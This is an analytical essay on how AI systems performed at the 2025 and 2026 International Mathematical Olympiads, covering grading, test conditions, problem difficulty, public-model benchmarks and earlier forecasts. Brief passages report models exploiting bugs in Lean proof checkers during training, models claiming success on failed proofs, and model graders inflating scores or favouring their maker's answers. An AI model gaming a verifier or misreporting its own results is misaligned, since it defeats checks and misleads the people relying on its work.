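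The marking schemes are internal and can be severe. Chen marked Problem 3 in 2025 and several times had to call over the person in charge of the problem to assure a leader that the scheme was that strict. The scheme also didn't cover some errors, such as a slightly wrong final value caused by a small, fixable slip, or an example that failed at only one number. An outside marker who had not seen the scheme could easily give such a script a point more or less than a coordinator would.

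That point would decide the medal for a system that scored exactly 35. But the scheme hardly matters for a complete and correct proof, which gets 7 under any sensible marking.

### Who marked the AI systems' proofs

DeepMind had IMO coordinators mark its answers. Luong and Lockhart write that the answers were "officially graded and certified" using the same criteria as for students' answers. They quote Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, who confirmed the 35 points and called the solutions "astonishing in many respects". Dolinar added that the graders found them clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

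Two people who had worked on the marking objected to claims of this kind, though neither named DeepMind. One, an Australian volunteer, wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of coordinators to check some proofs is very different from submitting them through a channel that all the responsible officials have endorsed. The other, in the forum post *A Brief Perspective from an IMO Coordinator*, described company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. Such a check leaves out the argument with a team leader and the discussion among coordinators that keeps marks consistent.

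Luong and Lockhart don't explain how the coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs, so it is unclear how closely the process resembled the marking of the students' proofs. Dolinar's statement is still good evidence that the answers were right. The two objections mainly concern the word "officially".

OpenAI hired its own markers. According to Wei's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, the three former medallists marked each proof independently and settled the score only when all three agreed. Myers wrote in Jiang's thread that he didn't think any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had taken part. So OpenAI's markers presumably worked without the official schemes, and they were judging the result of the company that hired them. Requiring all three to agree guards against one person's carelessness but doesn't make the panel independent of OpenAI.

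ByteDance and Harmonic had a computer check their Lean proofs. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, prefers this kind of confirmation. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, she wrote that she would never trust a language model to provide a proof she couldn't verify herself, and that AI proofs should be formally verifiable when accuracy matters. A Lean check doesn't require anyone to interpret a marking scheme, and it can't be biased toward colleagues. But Lean can only accept or reject a proof, so the two points that ByteDance's system earned for partial work on Problem 1 must have come from a human marker.

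Formal checking can fail even when the Lean statement matches the exam question. Myers pointed out that it is harder than one might hope to verify that a Lean file contains a valid proof of the right statement, because AI systems can discover bugs in the checking process during training.

### What the IMO would not confirm

Dolinar had been more guarded two days before he praised DeepMind's solutions. On 19 July, the closing day of the contest, the organisers announced that several AI companies had privately tested their models on the problems. They quoted Dolinar as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used, whether humans were involved and whether anyone could reproduce the results. But he said that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produced it.

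These two statements are consistent because the IMO had read DeepMind's answers and found them correct, but had not watched the company produce them. Davis and Marcus write that DeepMind's system ran "under the supervision of the IMO", which is more than DeepMind claimed.

Dolinar's guarded statement was probably about the companies that had cooperated with the IMO, including DeepMind. It refers to an event "later this morning", and OpenAI made its announcement that evening. Some readers nevertheless took the statement as a rebuke to OpenAI. The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* presented it that way, after the Australian host organisation answered a question about OpenAI by pointing to Dolinar's words.

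DeepMind and OpenAI both published their proofs within days of the contest, so anyone who distrusts the markers can read them, and several outsiders went through some of them. One reader, replying to the coordinator's forum post, checked both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and thought they would most likely all get full marks, although a long part of OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 went in circles. Davis and Marcus, who are critical of both companies, accept all ten solutions as correct but found OpenAI's noticeably worse as mathematics. On the geometry problem, DeepMind's model gave a classical argument, while OpenAI's turned the question into more than 300 lines of algebra.

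One participant in Jiang's thread couldn't follow OpenAI's proofs at all and worried that the score would depend on how charitable the marker was. That concern is fair when a proof has gaps, but an ugly proof is complete if a patient reader can confirm every step, and Davis and Marcus saw no reason to take points off for style.

The published proofs are the best evidence for Quanta's first premise, that AI systems solved five of the six problems, and they make the companies' choice of graders much less important. But they can't show how many failed attempts came before them or whether a person helped choose them.

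### The rules that nobody had set

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, anticipated this problem. On 28 June 2025, more than two weeks before the exam, he complained in Jiang's thread that AI teams could in effect set and mark their own homework. A team using Lean could choose how to translate each question, and might try several versions until its system made progress on one. A team using prose could produce a hundred solutions, pick the best by hand and then mark it itself. All of this would happen in private, and a team that did badly could say nothing. Buzzard had emailed the organisers to suggest an official Lean translation and received no reply.

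For prose proofs, Myers proposed that coordinators who had already marked students' work on a problem do the marking, and that the AI system itself decide which attempt to submit. For formal proofs, Myers proposed that everyone start from the same Lean statements. Myers (2025) published an unofficial set on 16 July in *IMO 2025 problem statements* and wrote that teams that failed to agree on a common version would deserve criticism for evading comparison. Harmonic nevertheless wrote its own statements. DeepMind met the demand for outside marking, but no company published its rules in advance.

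Terence Tao made the broadest version of the argument, in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Tao imagined a national team whose leader changes the format of the exam in various ways. The students still do all the mathematics, but a team that might miss bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some of the new ones. Most of the changes on Tao's list have a counterpart among the 2025 entries:

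| Tao's change to the exam | Counterpart among the AI entries |
|---|---|
| Students get days per problem, or months inside a time machine | Seed-Prover took days. DeepMind and OpenAI kept to 4.5-hour sessions but disclosed no computing totals |
| The leader rewrites the questions in a more convenient form | People translated the questions into Lean for Seed-Prover and Aristotle |
| Students may use textbooks, software or the internet | Seed-Prover and Aristotle used Lean. DeepMind gave its model a collection of good solutions |
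| The six students work together | Deep Think combined parallel attempts, and OpenAI's model had a "multi-agent" component |
| The leader suggests promising approaches | DeepMind gave general tips. Huang and Yang at first gave hints for two problems |
| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | DeepMind and OpenAI have not fully explained how they arrived at the proofs they submitted |
| A team that fails withdraws without anyone knowing | Outsiders can't tell |

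Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and contestants, unless someone other than the competing teams controls the test. He also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company had not disclosed beforehand. Davis and Marcus read this as a snub to OpenAI, but DeepMind had not disclosed its methods in advance either, and Tao later added that his remarks were not about any single result.

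### Best-of-n

Riehl concentrated on one item in this list, the best-of-*n* strategy. AI models often use it, producing *n* solutions and submitting the one judged best. She compared this to letting several students work independently and hand in only their best answer, which would probably improve human scores too.

A student with a 30% chance of solving each of five problems has about a 0.2% chance of solving all five (0.3⁵). If six such students work separately, the chance that at least one of them solves a given problem is about 88% (1 − 0.7⁶), and the chance that the group solves all five is about 53%. This assumes that the students' failures are independent and that somebody can reliably recognise a correct proof, which is often the hard part.

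It matters who chooses the best proof, because a mathematician who does so deserves some of the credit. If the system chooses, then telling good proofs from bad is one of its own abilities, and users benefit from it. OpenAI's model showed some ability to assess its own work when it gave no answer to Problem 6, but nobody outside the company has been able to test this ability.

Best-of-*n* selection was also not enough by itself. Even with 32 attempts to choose from, the strongest model in MathArena's first test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged only 13 points, six short of a bronze medal. If DeepMind and OpenAI did rely on selection, they must also have had better attempts, a better way of judging them, or far more of them.

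Mowshowitz accepted Tao's objections as valid but thought they changed little. He argued that almost any high school student would still score zero with extra time, teammates and a leader to pick the best answer. He also saw nothing unfair about letting an AI system run many copies of itself in a test, since it can do so in ordinary use. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the format explains the whole result. It is less helpful for the comparison with Olympiad contestants that "gold-medal level" implies, because they can already solve several of these problems alone.

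### The early announcement

OpenAI published its result at about six in the evening, Australian time, on 19 July, after the medal ceremony but before the closing party. *IMO 2025* complains that the students had held their medals for less than an hour. At the party, the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, told Myers she was happy for him to report that the jury and coordinators generally felt such an early announcement was rude and inappropriate. The coordinators generally thought that companies should wait at least a week. Buzzard called OpenAI's haste "quite distasteful" in another discussion among Lean users, *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025).

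People disagree about when the IMO had asked AI companies to announce their results. OpenAI's Noam Brown, whose account Willison recorded, said a member of the IMO's board had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody had requested a later date. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the board had originally asked all AI laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received recognition. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's announcement, said the companies working with the IMO had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July.

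All three accounts could be true. OpenAI was not one of the cooperating companies, so it may never have heard about an agreement made at that meeting. Brown said that about two months earlier the IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a Lean version of the contest, and that the company had declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. DeepMind also announced its result early, on 21 July rather than 28 July, and according to Hassabis it had the IMO's permission. ByteDance followed two days later.

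*IMO 2025*, written by a volunteer, also complains that press coverage of the contest had turned from the students to the AI systems. This is some evidence that the results drew attention at once, as Quanta's argument requires, though it concerns journalists, not research mathematicians.

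## Whether the five problems showed a new ability

A correct proof is evidence of a new ability only if earlier systems couldn't have written it. In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (7 August 2025), the researcher Greg Burnham argued that the Olympiad proofs mostly fail this test. He judged that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had ever solved. The exam therefore had almost no chance of revealing a new ability.

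Burnham claims only that nobody could tell from this exam whether the models had improved since the spring. Burnham's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published by Epoch AI before the contest, distinguished results that might generate hype from results that would reveal something new. If July's results were mostly of the first kind, they are weak evidence of a new ability.

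### How hard the problems were

Burnham measures difficulty with the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), on which Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates problems in steps of 5. The scale goes up to 60, but ratings above 50 are rare. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Chen (2025) reserves 5 for the easiest problems that belong at the IMO. Students from the top ten countries should solve a 15 comfortably, and 25 is the lowest rating at which members of the strongest teams might have trouble. Chen considers a 40 too hard to be the second problem of the day. He calls a 50 "brutal", and only a handful of students solve it.

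These are the ratings for 2025, with Burnham's view of what each problem demands:

| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | A single insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Doing the obvious thing |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | A fair amount of case-by-case analysis |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Doing the obvious thing |
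| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof |

The hardest problem any AI system solved was therefore rated 25. Google had announced in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest with the same format and similar difficulty. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, so the July 2025 results did not set a new record on this scale.

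Chen's ratings for earlier years show how unusual the 2025 exam was. In 24 of the 25 contests from 2000 to 2024, at least one problem was rated between 30 and 45. The exception was 2001, when no problem was rated above 25. Problem 3 is normally among the hardest, and only two from those years were rated as low as 25. Chen had given just two earlier IMO problems a 50, one in 2007 and one in 2020.

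No problem in 2025 had a difficulty rating between 25 and 50. A system that could solve problems rated 25 but nothing harder would have scored 35 points, and so would a system that could solve problems rated 45. This gap is the strongest part of Burnham's case. Because of it, the score can't show whether the new models were much better than their predecessors.

The comparison with AlphaProof is less convincing. AlphaProof needed days and an expert translation to solve its problem rated 40, whereas DeepMind's and OpenAI's 2025 models worked from the exam paper within the students' time limit. Burnham is right that the 2025 models had no chance to match AlphaProof's hardest solution, but solving lower-rated problems doesn't make their achievement smaller in every respect.

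The scale itself is also a problem. Chen calls the ratings personal opinion and, partly as a joke, "a whole lot of nonsense", though Burnham reasonably replies that they are about as close to an authoritative opinion as anyone can get. Chen also designed the scale for well-trained students. Different problems may be hard for a language model, in which case solving one rated 30 in May would not guarantee solving one rated 5 in July.

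### Problem 3, by doing the obvious thing

Problem 3 had the highest rating of the five, so it is the best place to look for something new. Chen, who marked students' answers to it, recalls on his blog, vEnhance, that he started it at about five in the morning and had a full solution on paper by six. He normally counts himself lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 within the 4.5 hours students get, and he knew then that the medal cutoffs would be high.

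The problem concerns functions *f* that turn each positive whole number into a positive whole number. Such a function is "bonza" if *f*(*a*) divides *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*) for all positive whole numbers *a* and *b*, where ^ means "to the power of". The task is to find the smallest number *c* such that *f*(*n*) is at most *cn* for every bonza function and every *n*.

The condition holds for every *a* and *b*, so the obvious approach is to try convenient values. The solution below closely follows Chen's *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025), except that step 6 uses 3 where Chen uses 5.

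1. Let *a* and *b* both equal *n*. Then *f*(*n*) divides *n*^*n* − *f*(*n*)^*f*(*n*). It certainly divides the second term, so it must divide *n*^*n* as well. This means that every prime factor of *f*(*n*) is also a prime factor of *n*. If *q* is prime, for example, *f*(*q*) is either 1 or a power of *q*.
2. Now let *a* be a prime *q*, let *b* be any number *n*, and suppose that *f*(*q*) is greater than 1. Then *q* divides *f*(*q*), so it divides *n*^*q* − *f*(*n*)^*f*(*q*). By Fermat's little theorem, a number raised to the power *q* leaves the same remainder as the number itself on division by *q*. Since *f*(*q*) is a power of *q*, we can use the theorem on both terms, repeatedly on the second, and conclude that *q* divides *n* − *f*(*n*).
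3. If *f*(*q*) is greater than 1 for infinitely many primes *q*, then infinitely many primes divide *n* − *f*(*n*). Zero is the only number with that property, so *f*(*n*) = *n* for every *n*. This function never exceeds *n*, so it is no obstacle to a small *c*.
4. In the remaining case, *f*(*r*) = 1 for every sufficiently large prime *r*. Suppose that some odd prime *q* still has *f*(*q*) greater than 1. By step 2, *q* divides *r* − 1 for all these large primes *r*. But a theorem of Dirichlet guarantees infinitely many primes that leave remainder 2 on division by *q*, and for those primes *q* doesn't divide *r* − 1. So *f*(*q*) = 1 for every odd prime *q*.
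5. Could an odd prime *p* divide *f*(*n*) for some other *n*? Let *a* = *n* and *b* = *p*. Since *f*(*p*) = 1, *f*(*n*) divides *p*^*n* − 1, and so *p* would divide it too. That is impossible, because *p*^*n* − 1 is one less than a multiple of *p*. So *f*(*n*) is always a power of 2, counting 1 as a power of 2.
6. Let *b* = 3. Since *f*(3) = 1, *f*(*n*) divides 3^*n* − 1. If *n* is odd, step 1 forces *f*(*n*) to be odd, so it equals 1. If *n* is even, the largest power of 2 that divides 3^*n* − 1 is four times the largest power of 2 that divides *n*. (For *n* = 2, 3^2 − 1 = 8. For *n* = 4, 3^4 − 1 = 80 = 16 × 5.) So *f*(*n*) is at most 4*n*.
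7. It remains to find a bonza function that reaches 4*n*. Let *f*(*n*) = 1 when *n* is odd, let *f*(4) = 16, and let *f*(*n*) = 2 for every other even *n*. The only case that needs thought is *a* = 4, where 16 has to divide *b*^4 − *f*(*b*)^16. If *b* is odd, *b*^4 leaves remainder 1 on division by 16 and *f*(*b*) = 1, so the difference is a multiple of 16. If *b* is even, both terms are multiples of 16. Since *f*(4) = 4 × 4, no smaller *c* will do, and the answer is 4.

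This still takes skill. Most people would not think of splitting the problem according to how many primes have *f*(*q*) greater than 1, and Chen's marking team saw students lose points for proving *f*(*p*) = 1 only for large primes. But the solver doesn't have to invent an object or a strategy. A trained contestant who sees a divisibility condition tries equal values, then primes, then small numbers, and here each attempt yields progress. The AI proofs that Burnham examined follow the same route with minor variations. They show that the models could carry out a long argument without error, and Burnham thinks models had been good at doing the obvious thing for some time.

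### Problems 1 and 6

Problem 1, about "sunny" lines covering a triangular grid of points, was the easiest for people. The key is to count the points on the edge of the triangle. There are 3(*n* − 1), and a line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two, so *n* such lines cover at most 2*n*. When *n* is 4 or more, 2*n* is less than 3(*n* − 1), so at least one of the lines must run along a side.

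Lines along the sides are never sunny. Removing one of them leaves a triangle one size smaller with the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduction leads to *n* = 3, where one can easily check that the number must be 0, 1 or 3. Chen needs one sentence for the reduction because a reader can picture it.

DeepMind's and OpenAI's models needed paragraphs of algebra for that step. Burnham suspects that language models still have nothing like human spatial intuition, and that the new ones simply had enough thinking time to work around this with algebra. But the workaround succeeded, and a student who proved an obvious geometric fact by pure algebra would probably be given credit for persisting.

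Problem 6 asked for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The natural guess is to leave a diagonal uncovered, which takes 4,048 tiles. The right answer is 2,112, or 2025 + 2 × 45 − 3, where 45 is the square root of 2025. A 4 × 4 grid is enough to show that the diagonal isn't best. Leaving the diagonal uncovered takes six tiles, but this arrangement takes five:

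```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Each letter is a tile and each dot is an uncovered square. Four thin tiles form a pinwheel around a square tile in the middle. A contestant who finds the right pattern for the large grid still has to prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles, which is even harder. According to Chen, a pattern that gives the answer was on the floor of Sunshine Coast airport, the closest one to the exam.

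None of the AI systems found the value 2,112, let alone a proof. Burnham infers this partly from MathArena's test, in which no model earned the point given for an arrangement with the right number of tiles.

Burnham would have learned more from a somewhat easier problem of the same kind. A small experiment in August gives some idea of how a model might have done on one. Burnham ran the public version of Deep Think six times on an IMO problem rated 35, which AlphaProof had also failed to solve and which seems to require some creativity. Deep Think got it wrong every time. A different version had reached gold-medal level, so the result is only a hint that the limit of prose-writing models that summer was closer to 25 than to 50.

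### What public models could do

Independent tests give a better idea of what was new, because they show how well the models already on sale could write proofs. Before 2025, most tests of AI on contest mathematics checked only the final answer. *Proof or Bluff* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) was the first study in which people marked leading models' proofs on a fresh, difficult contest. It used the six problems of the USAMO from March 2025.

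Petrov and colleagues eventually tested eleven reasoning models. Each model tried every problem four times, and two of the four markers independently scored each attempt out of seven. All the markers had been on their country's IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for it. The USAMO doesn't publish its marking schemes, so the researchers wrote their own, with points for partial progress.

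Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or less out of 42. Only one of their 168 solutions was perfect, an answer to Problem 1 by xAI's Grok 3. The other four models were the May version of DeepSeek-R1 (12.6 points), Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.3), o3 (9.1) and o4-mini (8.0), which earned most of their points on the two easiest problems.

The most common fault was bad logic, such as a step that didn't follow or a crucial claim dismissed as trivial. Models often found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. They also tended to repeat the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Some of these faults probably came from training on questions with a single numerical answer. Alibaba's QwQ, for instance, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition in Problem 5 and then gave "2" as its final answer.

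Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, then ran a similar test on the IMO, with one important difference. They let each model write 32 proofs of a problem and choose one by a knockout tournament in which the model itself judged every match. They repeated the whole process four times. These are the average marks, with Chen's ratings for comparison:

| Problem | MOHS rating | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) |
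|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

GPT-5 came out after the contest, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best publicly available model in July. Even these modest scores depended heavily on selection. One marker looked at some of the raw answers and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without selection.

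Gemini was able to solve Problem 3, but not consistently. Burnham credits it with a solution in the best of its four runs, while vEnhance goes too far in calling Problem 3 the one problem that a public model solved "consistently". No public model averaged a full 7 on any problem, and Gemini's average of 5.0 on Problem 3 makes 20 points over four runs. Three perfect proofs would already be worth 21, so Gemini can have produced at most two. Someone who ran it once could not have counted on a correct proof.

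The table also confirms the worry about using the MOHS scale for machines. If models found the same problems hard as students do, they would have done best on Problem 1. But Gemini scored 1.0 on it and 5.0 on Problem 3, which is supposed to be much harder. Every model scored close to zero on Problem 2. The new DeepMind and OpenAI models got full marks on both Problem 1 and Problem 2, so they were far ahead of the public models on the questions where Chen's ratings suggest there should be little difference. Burnham's argument obscures this gap because it relies on those ratings.

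Burnham's answer, that extra computing explains most of the gap, is reasonable. Choosing among 32 attempts already helped a lot, and Huang and Yang (2025) had reported solving all five problems with the public Gemini model in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, an early version of their paper. On this reading, Gemini could already solve the problems but rarely did so in a single attempt. Geometry programs such as AlphaGeometry 2 had also been solving problems like Problem 2 for a year.

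The USAMO test comes close to measuring when public models became better at writing proofs, because the same team marked successive models on the same problems. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 0.9 points, and its successor o4-mini averaged 8.0. The original version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.0 points, and the 28 May version scored 12.6. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that the improvement came in the spring, before the Olympiad.

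However, Petrov and colleagues identify Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only one of the four better models available before the USAMO problems became public, so the other three may have seen solutions in training. They also marked the later models without full anonymity. DeepSeek's new version is the most doubtful case, because it fell to 2.9 points on the fresh IMO problems, even with 32 attempts to choose from. The change of problems could explain some of that fall, but so could earlier exposure to the USAMO solutions. Gemini's scores are more trustworthy, and they suggest a smaller improvement in the spring that left public models well short of a medal.

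### Five proofs without a mistake

Burnham does think the Olympiad showed one real advance, in reliability. DeepMind's and OpenAI's systems each submitted one answer per problem, and all ten were complete proofs without logical gaps. However the systems selected their answers internally, they had to choose a single proof without being told which one was right.

Solving five problems in a row is much harder than solving each of them some of the time. If a system has the same chance of success on every problem and its failures are independent, it needs about an 87% chance on each to have even a 50% chance of solving all five (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a perfect proof in at most half of its runs, even on its best problem. One exam is too little data to estimate the new systems' success rates, and a company whose system failed could have chosen not to report it. Still, two companies'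 systems solved the same five problems perfectly, which would be very unlikely if they were only as reliable as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Students usually know when they can't solve a problem, but in the USAMO test the models almost always claimed to have succeeded. The main exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. A mathematician using the seven weakest models would have had to read 168 supposed proofs to find the one that worked. Petrov and colleagues concluded that nobody could trust mathematics from these models without carefully checking it.

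The models were also weak at judging proofs. Petrov and colleagues gave three models a correct solution and a marking scheme, then asked them to grade the USAMO answers. Two, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, inflated the scores by a factor of up to 22. The third, o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks but favoured answers from OpenAI's models. A system that can't tell a good proof from a bad one can't choose reliably among its own attempts, however many it makes. By July, the best systems must have either improved at this or produced so few bad proofs that it hardly mattered.

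Proofs in prose are a good test of this kind of reliability because mathematicians largely agree on what makes them valid, even though no computer program can settle the question. Burnham suggests that a model that learns to meet such a standard might do the same in other fields where experts recognise good work but can't write down a rule for checking it. The Olympiad shows this only for mathematical arguments of moderate difficulty.

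The July results don't support the capability claim if "capabilities" means the hardest problem an AI system can solve, because the hardest one solved was easier than two that AI had solved before. If the word means how reliably a system produces correct proofs, the results do show a large gain over the models the public was using. The second meaning matters more to Kakaes's story, because the mathematicians in it had dismissed AI for making too many errors, not for failing at the hardest Olympiad problems. Even Chen, who found the first five problems "surprisingly accessible", was impressed by how far language models had come since 2024.

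But we can't infer from the size of this gain how suddenly it came. DeepMind and OpenAI developed their systems in private, and outsiders saw the results all at once. Reliability might have improved steadily over several months and still looked like a jump on the day of the announcements.

### The 2026 Olympiad

The next year's contest took place in Shanghai in July 2026. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that dots-note-3.0 had solved all six problems and scored 42 out of 42. The model, made by the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), was the lightest of the three in its family and was still in beta testing.

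Huawei's system Celia also scored full marks, according to AFP's report in The Standard. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. The conditions were clearer than in 2025. Companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention during testing and that the IMO's organisers graded the company's answers.

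This extended beyond the companies that had prepared an entry. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All four scored 42, whereas the best public model had averaged 13 a year earlier.

By then, the mathematician Daniel Litt could tell Burnham in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every frontier model had reached gold on the 2025 IMO. He treats this as a baseline for what to expect. Models released after July 2025 may have seen the solutions to those problems, but that can't explain full marks on the new problems in 2026.

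The limit of five problems in 2025 was therefore real, but it didn't last long. Whether we can conclude that AI could now solve any problem as hard as 2025's Problem 6 depends on how hard the 2026 problems were. As a rough check, five of the 630 contestants had perfect scores in 2025 and seven of 666 did in 2026, so the later exam was not obviously much easier for the best students. This doesn't establish that any of its problems deserved a difficulty rating of 50.

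The perfect scores don't show when the improvement happened either. The best AI score rose by one problem a year, from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, with no change of pace in 2025. But these scores aren't directly comparable, because each exam had different problems and the 2024 system worked for days on translated questions. The maximum score is also 42, so a model could be far better than the ones that got full marks in 2026 without scoring any higher.

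## Who had expected a gold-medal score

Kakaes writes in Quanta Magazine that the results "shocked" mathematicians, few of whom had expected AI to get so good so quickly. They could have been surprised by the score, by its arrival in 2025 rather than years later, or by the kind of system that achieved it. DeepMind's near miss in 2024 had come from a specialised prover, whereas the 2025 score came from a general-purpose language model writing prose.

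In 2022, hardly any forecasters expected AI to reach a gold-medal score by 2025. By the summer of 2025, many thought some AI system might well do so, but few expected it of a language model.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Alexander Wei later led OpenAI's Olympiad work. In 2021 his PhD adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, had him forecast how good AI would be at mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a collection of contest questions with short answers, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. He recalled this when he announced OpenAI's result, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

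Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him.

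A former silver medallist who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest, replied to Christiano. In a year like 2015, the medallist wrote, a dedicated program might score 35 points without being remotely able to solve the sixth problem, which was in combinatorics. The 2025 results followed that pattern, but the medallist was imagining a program with special solvers for geometry and certain kinds of equation.

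The largest set of early forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

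One of the 172 questions asked in which year an AI would win gold at the IMO. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers with what happened, along with those on three other tests of AI. These are the chances that each group gave to the actual outcome:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the IMO in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
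| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups gave the Olympiad result the lowest chance of the four AI results. They were too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology. Those machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. But the four AI results all depended on much the same progress in language models, so someone who underestimated that progress would have got all four wrong.

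Across all resolved questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend. Such an algorithm would have been little help with the Olympiad. Christiano remarked in 2022 that there was almost no trend to extend, because few people had worked on getting machines to prove theorems.

The tournament is strong evidence that gold by 2025 looked very unlikely in 2022, but it doesn't show what people expected just before the Olympiad. Participants made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and nearly two years before it released its first reasoning model.

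### Prices in the months before the contest

Expectations changed quickly after 2021. Mowshowitz reproduces a series of median forecasts for the year of the first AI gold medal. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024, the month of DeepMind's silver-level result. The last forecast was one year later than the actual gold-medal score in 2025.

Even the last of those dates may make forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. The series probably comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) covers only systems whose code is public. At one point, the median prediction from its 284 forecasters was April 2026. Neither OpenAI's model nor DeepMind's was open source, so these forecasters were predicting something harder than what happened in July 2025.

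Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, had a market called *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, based on Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement. Traders collectively put the chance above 80% in early 2025, and one called the jump to 85% "a pretty crazy vibeshift" from the year before. Their estimate later fell to 45%, by which time some 2,900 people had traded.

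A smaller market dealt only with the 2025 exam. Copies of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* don't show the date, but the number of traders can only grow, so it puts the prices in order:

| Traders on Manifold so far | Chance of gold in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 52 | 77% |
| 142 | 69% |
| 216 | 52% |
| 294 | 44% |
| 318 | 38% |

The comments give rough dates for the later prices. When the price was 52%, traders on Manifold were discussing language models' poor scores on the USA Mathematical Olympiad and Gemini 2.5 Pro's better result in April. At 38%, they were also citing a study from June. Confidence fell during the spring, and by the time the price reached 44%, traders thought gold less likely than not. Mikhail Samin, who had bet in 2023 that gold by 2027 was more than 70% likely, thought market prices had been far too low for the past year.

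Burnham was more confident than the traders, but he was predicting something easier. In the forecast that Epoch AI published before the contest, he gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, assuming that Google would publish a result. AlphaProof had taken days over its 2024 problems, and Burnham did not think the time limit mattered much. The Manifold market, however, paid out only if an AI kept to the students' 4.5-hour sessions and reliable publications reported the score within a month.

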